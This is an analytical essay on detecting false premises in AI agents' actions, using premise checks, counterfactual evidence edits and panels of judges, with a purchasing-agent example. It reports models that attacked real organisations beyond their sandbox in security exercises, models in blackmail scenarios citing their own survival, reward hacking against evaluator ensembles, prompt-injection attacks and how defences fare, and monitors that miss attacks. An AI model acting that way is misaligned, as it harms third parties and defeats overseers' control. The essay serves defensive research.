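The software could check the discount the way it checks the quotation in a code edit. It could require the agent to copy the exact words of the offer, then search for them in the tool outputs, ignoring anything the agent wrote itself. This would catch a discount the agent had made up, but not a misreading, such as applying a genuine offer on desks to chairs, unless the software also compared the product codes.

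The agent must not be able to create the evidence that the program checks. In tests by Guo and colleagues, some agents wrote a missing document themselves, so the program should check that a download tool returned the file, not merely that the file exists. A ledger is good evidence of a payment only if the agent cannot add entries to it.

A check also needs an independent source when the evidence itself may be false. The agents in EnvTrustBench sent reports to a false address because a message in their environment recommended it. Comparing the address with that message would have wrongly confirmed it.

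The choice of which condition to check can matter even when a good source is available. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. A program that compared names loosely might have approved the attack. A list of permitted network addresses from the people running the exercise would have excluded the company.

No program can decide whether the chairs are good value, because that depends on what the company wants. A program can enforce a rough substitute, such as a maximum price or a minimum customer rating, but somebody has to choose the limit. Testing the imaginary checkout flaw on the live shop would already be an attack. As with other reported flaws, the safe way to check it is to try to reproduce it on an isolated copy.

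### Stale facts, missing predicates and wrong blocks

A premise can become false between the check and the action. Suppose a supplier changes its prices at random, on average once every ten days. The chance of a change within t days is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 0.03% if the agent orders five minutes after the check, but 9.5% if it waits a day for approval. The program should therefore repeat the check just before the order is sent.

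Making the premise part of the action is even better. If the order states a maximum price of 120 euros a chair, the shop can reject it when the price has risen above that, which leaves no gap between the check and the purchase. This works only if the shop's software supports such conditions. An edit that quotes existing code has the same protection, because it fails if the quoted code has changed.

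Missing predicates are harder to notice, because an action passes if the program finds nothing to check. Suppose the purchasing tool accepts only a product and a quantity. The order for sixty chairs then contains no price to compare, and the company pays 7,200 euros when forty chairs would have cost 4,800. If the tool also requires the expected price, the agent has to enter 84 euros, and a program can compare that with the supplier's price of 120. Designers can expose an agent's assumptions by requiring them in the tool call. Althoubi draws the same conclusion about code edits, which are easier to make safe if their form includes something to check.

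Wrong blocks often come from treating an incomplete list as complete. The shell-command verifier objected to genuine options because it had not found them in the help text. For the same reason, a purchasing agent restricted to approved suppliers would turn away a new seller offering a real discount. The program should distinguish evidence against a premise from a lack of evidence for it. A price of 120 euros on the supplier's page contradicts a quoted price of 84, but a seller's absence from the company's list is only a reason to look the seller up.

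A predicate can also be false because the action has not yet made it true. Some of StateMirror's false alarms concerned files that the action or an earlier step would have created. In live use, it therefore blocks an action only when the false predicate is a necessary precondition, such as the existence of a file the agent is trying to read. It lets the agent create missing files and run tests that might fail because another component is missing, since the failure could be what the agent needs to investigate.

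The harm from wrongly blocking an action depends on whether the opportunity will still be there later. Althoubi treats a refused action as recoverable, which is reasonable for a file that the agent can reread and edit a moment later. But a discount that ends at midnight may expire before anyone reviews the refusal. If the seller allows free cancellation, the software could reserve the discounted goods and finish checking before it pays.

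## Tests of counterfactual checks: changing the evidence to see whether the decision changes

Premise verification works only for premises that someone thinks to check, and an order for sixty chairs may depend on dozens of premises. A counterfactual check, which changes the agent's evidence and reruns the agent, can show which premises affect its decision. Anthropic used this method to find out why its models had attacked real systems. Other researchers have built versions that run before each action, but these look for hidden commands rather than bargains that do not exist. In an audit that used deliberately difficult cases, one of these checks blocked almost half of the legitimate actions.

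### How much of a decision rests on one premise

Let E be the evidence as the agent found it, and E′ the same evidence after an edit that makes one premise false. The effect of that premise on an action a is

Δ = P(a | E) − P(a | E′).

A language model's choices are partly random, so the tester estimates each probability by rerunning the agent many times from the same point (resampling).

Suppose the purchasing agent has read an email offering 30% off orders of sixty chairs or more. In 20 reruns with the original email, it orders sixty chairs 18 times. When the tester edits the email so that the offer covers only desks, the agent orders sixty chairs in 3 of 20 reruns. Δ is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, so the decision depends largely on the discount, and a program should verify the discount before the order goes out. The test does not show that the discount is real, because the agent would respond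 the same way to a forged email.

If the agent instead orders the chairs in 17 of the 20 edited reruns, Δ is 0.05. With so few reruns, differences of up to about 0.2 can easily arise by chance. The agent gives the discount as its reason but does not seem to be acting on it. Verifying the discount would then be of little use, since the agent would probably place the order even if the discount turned out not to exist. The software should hold the order until somebody finds out why the agent is placing it.

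If the agent invented the discount, there is no email for the tester to edit. The tester can instead add evidence that contradicts the discount, such as a "no discounts" notice on the supplier's price page.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two probabilities by taking the difference of their logarithms, log P(a | E) − log P(a | E′). For the chair order, this gives log(0.90/0.15), or about 1.8. A fall from 2% to 0.2% would score higher, at 2.3, although it affects fewer than one run in fifty. The log difference therefore helps detect influence on rare actions, while the plain difference in probability is easier to use when deciding which premise to verify.

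The same test works for other kinds of evidence. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes erasing an object from a self-driving model's camera image after the model has cited that object as a reason for its action. The paper then compares both the new reasoning and path with the originals, since either can change without the other.

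### Edited evidence in the incident study

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment applied this method to three models that had attacked real organisations during security exercises. The researchers edited each trajectory at a chosen point, reran the model from there and had another language model classify the resulting behaviour. They did this only after the attacks, so it could not have prevented any harm.

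| Model | What the researchers counted | Edit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Reruns with actions outside the sandbox | None | About 45% |
| | | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Research model | Reruns in which it backed off within ten actions | None | 5.5% |
| | | Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| | | Reasoning made to open neutrally | 14% |
| | | Reasoning made to open by saying the target was real | 100% |
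| Opus 4.7 | Reruns in which it accessed the real company's system | None | 69% |
| | | Record of a long-established business | 67% |
| | | Banner forbidding access | 23% |
| | | Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

The Mythos 5 figures were measured at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing its malicious package. The researchers added signs of a real internet, such as genuine certificate details, to what the model saw. The model then said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it acted about as often as before. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at the real package index "or a very complete simulation" and proceeded anyway.

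This could mean that the model did not care whether its target was real. But a target that might be real can still be very unlikely to be, so the edit may have raised a doubt without making the premise false. The researchers then tried a stronger edit, stating that the server was a "live host on the public internet". With this line added, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 did respond to the premise, but only when the evidence left no room for doubt, which is far too high a standard for stopping an action that could harm strangers.

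The research model's decision to back off depended on signs that the company was real, since it never backed off when the company looked fictitious. The statement that the target was real raised the rate of backing off to 100%, from 14% with the neutral opening. The neutral opening serves as a control because interrupting the model's reasoning may itself make it more cautious. The 100% result shows that the model would stop once its reasoning contained the right conclusion, but not that ordinary evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

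In another experiment, the researchers replayed the period when this model was testing whether the internet was real and showed it only unambiguous evidence that it was real. The model never attacked the real targets, but it always began looking for others that might be simulated, because correcting one false premise had not removed its reason to find another.

Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so further evidence that it was real made little difference. Its attack depended on the premise that it had permission. With the banner in place, most of the remaining activity was reading public pages or user data, and only 2.1% of reruns included more aggressive actions such as changing data or trying to bypass a login. A verifier for the research model should therefore check whether the target is part of the exercise, while one for Opus 4.7 should check who authorised the access.

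### Fading reminders and hypothetical questions

Testers can edit instructions as well as evidence. The Anthropic researchers inserted a message shortly before Mythos 5's harmful actions, telling it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the message came last in its prompt, 55% when one of the model's own turns followed it, 45% when two did, and 40% when three did. Without the message, the model never stopped. The other two models showed the same pattern.

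The reminder was still in the prompt three turns later, so the model had not lost access to it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) makes the same distinction in long conversations, where a model may correctly recall a rule and still fail to follow it. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses the term "behavioral state decay" for when requirements and known facts stop influencing an agent's next decision. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to insert a short reminder just before the agent is likely to go wrong. A tester should also vary the position of an edit, because a rule that works as the last line of a prompt may have much less effect at the top of a long one.

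Asking the agent what it would do takes less computation than rerunning it. But the research model said in 225 answers that it would stop if its target were real, and in 210 of those answers it carried on with the task.

The answer and the action do not strictly contradict each other, just as a driver who would stop at a red light still drives on if he thinks it is green. The edited reruns also support the answer, since the model did stop when its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real. Asking the question therefore identified a premise worth checking, but it was a poor safeguard because the model itself judged whether the premise held. The harness could instead check the target against a list of permitted systems.

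### Checks that run before each action

Most run-time counterfactual checks defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or email that the agent will read. *MELON* (2025) describes an early check that replaces the user's request with a neutral task but keeps the tool outputs. If the model still proposes a similar tool call, the call probably came from a command in those outputs.

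AttriGuard, the system built by He and colleagues, keeps the user's request and weakens the tool outputs:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. Another language model rewrites the tool outputs so that they still inform the agent but no longer direct it. For example, a direct instruction to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text recommends sending it.
3. The agent chooses again using the rewritten outputs. Its earlier actions stay the same, so that the two runs do not drift apart.
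4. If the agent proposes the same call, AttriGuard runs it. If the tool is the same but the inputs differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. AttriGuard blocks any other call.

The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. The attack rates below are averages over four standard kinds of attack, and the time and token figures come from one of the four.

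| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | With AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B alone | With AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 16.9% | 0% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 57.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Time per task | 11.5 s | 32.4 s | 14.2 s | 41.2 s |
| Agent's input tokens per task | 11,900 | 12,800 | 22,800 | 45,400 |

The check almost tripled the time per task and doubled the number of tokens Llama used. The token increase for Gemini looks small because the unprotected agent had spent many tokens carrying out the attackers' commands. Attackers who could see how AttriGuard responded and try up to 200 times succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama.

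False blocks were more of a problem in long tasks. With AttriGuard, Llama completed roughly 20% fewer ordinary travel tasks, some of which needed up to 18 tool calls. He et al. attribute this drop to random differences between the two runs. If these differences wrongly block 2% of calls, an 18-call task has about a 30% chance of at least one false block.

The strength of the edit also matters. With GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2% of attacks still succeeded when the edit only turned structured data into plain sentences. Removing direct commands as well brought this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 76.5% to 70.6%. A further rewrite, which weakened claims that an action was necessary, reduced task completion to 67.6%.

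### Why legitimate actions can look like attacks

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent has to look up her account number. The user authorised the payment, even though it depends on the tool output. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 cases in which they moved a value such as the account number from the user's request to a legitimate tool result, without changing the action. They scored each case with a reconstruction of the method in *CausalArmor* (2026), which removes one passage at a time to measure its influence.

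In all 24 cases, the action looked more like an attack when the value came from the tool. On average, this harmless change affected the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as paying someone else. A threshold that avoided every false alarm missed 75% of unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 62.5% with another.

Ahad and colleagues then tested AttriGuard, which blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but either way the check did not separate the two groups well. Many unauthorised actions passed automatically because the agent proposed exactly the same call in its second run, so they never reached the model that judged whether a call fitted the user's request.

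This result is much worse than the original test's, partly because the two studies measured different things. He and colleagues counted attacks that succeeded over whole tasks, while the audit counted individual blocks in cases designed to be hard to tell apart. When Ahad and colleagues let agents complete 14 tasks with conflicting text in the tool outputs, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. But it also blocked nine authorised actions, and in all nine cases the agent failed to achieve what the user had authorised.

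### Adapting the check to false bargains

A check for false bargains cannot use AttriGuard's rule unchanged. An agent that has made up a discount may still order the chairs when the tool outputs are weakened, because nothing in them supported the discount. AttriGuard would let that order through. The warning sign of an invented premise is that the agent still acts after the tester removes the evidence it cites. If removing the supplier's email stops the order, the agent was using the email, and the program should verify the offer, because blocking such orders would also block real discounts.

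Experiments with altered tool results suggest that agents often rely heavily on those results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by replacing correct information in tool results with plausible errors. The models repeated the error in 68.0% of cases when it came from a web search, 40.1% when it came from another model's summary of a document, and 35.5% when it came from a program that did calculations. They still adopted the false search result 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. For example, all 14 models had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving altered search results.

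In a smaller search test, four more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted roughly half of the plausible errors. Some models in the main study questioned a false result in their reasoning, or stated the correct answer there, but still gave the user the false one. Telling the models to verify results reduced such errors for all three tools and mostly preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

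However, if an agent acts the same way after evidence is removed, that doesn't prove it made something up. Soni found that models sometimes ignore tool results and answer from memory. If an agent remembers the right price, deleting the price from a tool output may not change what it does. An unchanged action is therefore a reason to look for another source.

### Choosing an edit

A model can reject an implausible edit to evidence it normally relies on, so a tester who uses only such edits might wrongly conclude that the evidence has little effect on its decisions. When Yang and colleagues replaced search results with unrelated answers, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, models adopted those answers only 12.6% of the time.

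Edits to an agent's reasoning have a similar problem. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied scenarios in which models could blackmail somebody. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern had little effect on the blackmail rate. The researchers also had each model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A model may ignore or quickly overwrite a sentence that does not fit its own reasoning.

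In the same study, the models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", but removing these had almost no effect on whether they chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect, and were harder to remove because the models tended to write the same idea again later. To measure an idea's full effect, the researchers had to keep resampling until it stayed out of the reasoning.

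Evidence that a tester removes can also keep influencing the agent. Macar and colleagues gave a model a hint that favoured a wrong answer, then copied its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The reasoning still made the wrong answer more likely, even though it never mentioned the hint. Deleting the supplier's email is therefore not enough if the agent has already written a plan for spending the savings. The tester should rerun the agent from a point before it read the email, or edit the plan as well.

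Removing one source may also change nothing because another source supports the same premise. If both an email and a web page mention the discount, the agent may still order sixty chairs after the tester deletes either one, but not after the tester deletes both. Tests that remove only one passage at a time would not show that the order depends on the discount.

The right edit depends on what the tester wants to know. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of search results to show what the agent would have done without it. But deleting the supplier's email would also remove the list price and the delivery date, so a change in the decision might not be due to the discount. Changing only the sentence about the discount would test its effect more precisely. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) separates changing the evidence from changing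 its explanation or the action taken. For instance, a tester could leave the email intact and ask whether its discount might apply to desks.

A counterfactual check can also keep the words and change only their source. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this in 450 tasks, attributing the same statement to either a trusted or an untrusted source. The agent's action differed in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence and in 1.7% of cases where it supported that evidence. The same comparison would show whether a purchasing agent treats an offer from a stranger like one from the supplier.

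### Replaying the rest of the run

After an edit, the agent may take a step it did not take in the original run, so the record of that run contains no reply to it. Carrying out the new step in the real world could place an order or repeat an attack. Anthropic had a Claude model write the missing tool outputs, but warns that these may not match what the real environment would have returned. This is a problem when the premise being tested is whether the environment is real. The reruns also started partway through each trajectory, so a model may have kept behaving badly because its earlier actions were already in the prompt.

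A saved copy of a test environment can provide genuine replies without touching real systems, but it may not behave exactly like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved an environment in 24 states and made its tools fail at random. The copies restored from each state behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed all the differences.

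A tester who compared only restored copies would have missed this error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend rerunning an unedited copy and comparing it with the original run before interpreting any edit. Their experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the differences never changed its final score, so it is unclear how much such errors would affect an agent's decisions.

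## Tests of ensemble disagreement: asking several judges

Ensemble disagreement tests a belief by showing the same evidence to several judges, whereas a counterfactual check shows changed evidence to the same agent. If the judges interpret the evidence differently, the software treats the agent's belief as doubtful. The method does not need a program that can look up the premise, so it can cover beliefs that premise verification cannot, such as how to read an ambiguous email. In tests on agents, disagreement was a fairly good warning of error, but agreement was much weaker evidence that a belief was correct than one would expect from the number of judges, because language models often make the same mistakes.

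Suppose the purchasing agent believes that a supplier takes 30% off orders of sixty chairs. The software can get further opinions in three ways. It can ask the same model several times from the same point in the run, to check whether the belief depends on chance. It can show the supplier's email to a new copy of the model that has not seen the rest of the run, to check whether the history affected how the agent read the email. Or it can ask different models, which may make different mistakes because they were trained differently.

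### Semantic entropy

Suppose the software asks the model ten times what each chair would cost. Six answers amount to 84 euros, although one of them says "30% off the list price" and another gives the total for sixty chairs, 5,040 euros. Three answers say 120 euros and one says 100. Semantic entropy measures how much such answers differ in meaning. The software first groups answers that mean the same thing, for example by having a language model test whether each implies the other. If group k contains a share p_k of the answers, the semantic entropy is

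H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

With natural logarithms, the example gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the result by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here is 0.39. Without the grouping, ten wordings of one answer would score as high as ten different answers. The score does not indicate which answer is right. The supplier here offers no discount, so the most common answer is wrong.

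In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the measure to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another sample would probably differ. A model that gives the same false answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0.

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already found this limit. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers, and the language model tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining several reward models reduced this problem, and that combinations worked better when the reward models had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated the problem, because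 all the reward models in a group sometimes made similar errors.

### Repeated samples of an agent's actions

Before a real purchase, the software cannot safely repeat the whole run, but it can sample the next tool call several times without carrying it out.

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, with eight small open models and ten samples per request. They used AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well each method separated right calls from wrong ones. Semantic entropy scored between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the tasks. The probability the model assigned to a single call scored between 0.71 and 0.81. This second method needed only one sample, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

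The extra samples added little because models assign high probability to the tokens in their tool calls, even when the calls are wrong. The average token had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 when the models answered factual questions. In one case, a model added an unwanted year, 1882, to a lookup of Rodin's sculpture The Kiss, and all its samples contained the same mistake.

Ye's team also included 240 requests the tool could not fulfil. Each model still called the tool for between 37 and 215 of them, which is close to acting on an imaginary opportunity. When the researchers mixed these calls with simple requests the tool could fulfil, semantic entropy scored 0.76 and the single-call probability scored 0.81.

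Disagreement among just three samples can be a reliable sign that a tool call is wrong. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, asked three open models for the same tool call three times and compared the tool names and inputs. When the samples disagreed, the call was wrong at least 99% of the time, but disagreement caught only 79% of the wrong calls by one model, 73% by another and 45% by the third. The high precision probably reflects the tasks, which were mostly calculations with one correct call. If several calls would work equally well, samples can differ without any being wrong.

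Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, repeated whole runs, in which agents answered questions by searching a fixed set of documents. Four models worked through 200 questions ten times each, and disagreement detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed worked better than taking a majority vote:

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agreed | Share of questions on which all three agreed |
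|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Part of the gain comes from setting aside hard questions, on which runs are more likely to differ. The filter cannot remove errors that an agent makes consistently, and these accounted for 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. A more consistent agent is therefore not necessarily easier to check this way. Three runs cost 3 to 15 cents per question, which is negligible for an order worth thousands of euros but would add up if the software repeated every step.

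Comparing whole runs can also exaggerate disagreement, since two agents may do the same things in a slightly different order. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares actions only where runs have reached the same state. In one household task, five of ten runs began by looking around and the other five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 20 made the same choice, so agreement at that point was 0.44. Later, all ten runs reached a second countertop and acted identically from there on.

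This method's predictions of whether an agent would usually succeed had an average AUROC of 0.81 across three models and three test environments, compared with 0.63 for entropy over whole sequences of actions. It did worst in an online shop, at 0.64 to 0.72. Every purchase there follows much the same steps (search, click, choose options, buy), so agents can agree while buying the wrong product.

Asking the agent how confident it is would take less computation, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.77, while Mehta measured 0.48 to 0.55, which is close to guessing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

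### Five judges who share a mistake

Suppose five judges decide whether a discount is real, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 0.058.

Now suppose that something, such as a badly worded email, misleads all five judges in 10% of cases. Each judge's overall error rate stays at 20% if it also errs independently in one-ninth of the remaining cases. The majority is then wrong in 10% of cases because of the shared error and in about another 1% by coincidence.

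| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared error in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is wrong | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| All five are right | 33% | 50% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | 0.1% | 17% |

A unanimous verdict is almost certainly right when the judges' errors are independent, but about one in six is wrong with the shared error, even though the judges are individually just as accurate and agree more often. Adding judges would not help much, because even a very large panel would be wrong in the 10% of cases that mislead everyone.

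Holding an order whenever even one judge doubts the discount does not help much either. With the shared error, this stricter rule catches 90% of false discounts, compared with 89% under a majority vote, but it also holds half of the orders based on real discounts, compared with 11%.

Researchers often summarise shared errors by their correlation, which is 0 when the judges err independently and 1 when they always err together. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

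n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the example, ρ is 0.44, so the five judges are worth about 1.8. However large the panel, the figure cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.3. It describes how much information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if different companies had built them.

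Later studies measured the correlation for panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked models from seven developers how one sentence relates to another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two responses.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
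|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same six plus five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but an agent's judges also have to read ambiguous messages.

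GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time in the main test by Hossain and colleagues, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A leading model and a small open one shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding weaker judges to the six leading models therefore doubled the information in the panel and raised its majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The weaker judges also added errors of their own, and the three leading models from different companies did slightly better without them, at 93.3%.

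A vote can thus be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a wrong majority usually had at least one dissenter, but taking the majority answer discarded that warning. Voting also costs more. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points at three times the cost.

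Errors that judges share do more damage when an agent can keep searching for something that every judge approves. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on the combined scores of several evaluator models. The model's accuracy on maths problems improved at first, then fell while the scores kept rising. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains this by dividing the judges' error into a part that differs between them and a part they share. Disagreement reveals only the part that differs, so the trained model can still exploit the shared part.

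### Judges without the history

Judges can also share an error because they have all read the same misleading history. Anthropic tested the effect of removing that history in its September 2026 assessment of the agents that had attacked real organisations. It showed the tool outputs from Mythos 5's run, one at a time, to separate instances of the model and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the run. The figures were 66% and 31% for the evidence that the research model gathered while testing whether the internet was real.

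These gaps probably overstate the effect of the history. The researchers asked the fresh instances a direct question, but the figures for the original runs count only what the models wrote unprompted. A judge that called everything real would also have scored very well on this test. Before relying on fresh instances, a tester should also show them outputs from simulated systems and count the false alarms.

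In replays that kept the history, by contrast, the research model reached the same false conclusion 75% of the time. If the software had taken a majority vote of five such replays, and the replays were independent, the majority would have been wrong about 90% of the time, which is worse than trusting a single replay. All five would have agreed on the false conclusion 24% of the time, so disagreement would still have given a warning in most cases. But if a more misleading history had misled 99% of replays, all five would have agreed on the false conclusion 95% of the time.

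In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) observed a similar effect in long factual answers by small models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that immediately followed another false claim than for the initial ones, although the later claims were almost four times as numerous. Once a false statement is part of the text, every new sample continues from it. Checking for disagreement is therefore most useful before the agent has built on its mistake.

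Giving the same history to a different model has mixed results. At the point where the research model was about to attack its neighbours, Anthropic sampled the next step from nine Claude models. Opus 5, Opus 4.7 and the research model almost always proceeded, so a panel of these three would have approved the attack nearly unanimously. The older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, so including either of them would usually have revealed a disagreement, much as the small open models did in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. However, all nine models came from one company, and the test covered a single decision.

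For ordinary work, the benefit of a fresh instance is less certain. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh review. A fresh review takes fairly little compute, since the reviewer typically reads about 5,000 tokens rather than a history of 50,000 or more.

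A reviewer from another model family may help more than a second review by the same model. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers found the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct ones. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful correction, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different family. The reviewer from the different family found fewer errors, but it was the only one that significantly improved accuracy.

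### What a judge without context misses

A fresh judge may lack facts it needs. In Song's experiment, some planted errors made the work unsuitable for its intended setting. Fresh reviewers found 13% of these, while reviewers with the full history found 18%. Song did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, but the original conversation would help a reviewer judge what the work was for.

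An agent's reasoning can both mislead a judge and inform it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a Claude model that reviews trajectories afterwards, on the same incidents. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it saw the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The research model's reasoning, however, revealed the attack, because the model had eventually recognised and described the harm. The monitor flagged nothing in that model's messages, tool calls or tool outputs, perhaps because they did not make clear that the model had harmed anyone.

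A judge also needs information about what the agent is allowed to do. Another Anthropic classifier reviews each action in the company's coding product before it runs. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. The company suggests that the research model's run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block.

For the chair order, a fresh judge that sees only the supplier's email might notice that the discount covers desks, but it would not see the supplier's later message to an employee extending the offer to chairs. If the software adds the agent's notes to supply that fact, it may also pass on a discount that the agent invented. The judge should instead receive the original messages and tool outputs, labelled with their sources, along with the user's instructions. The software can then request one verdict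 before showing the judge the agent's reasoning and another afterwards. If the reasoning changes the verdict without pointing to any new evidence, the order should wait.
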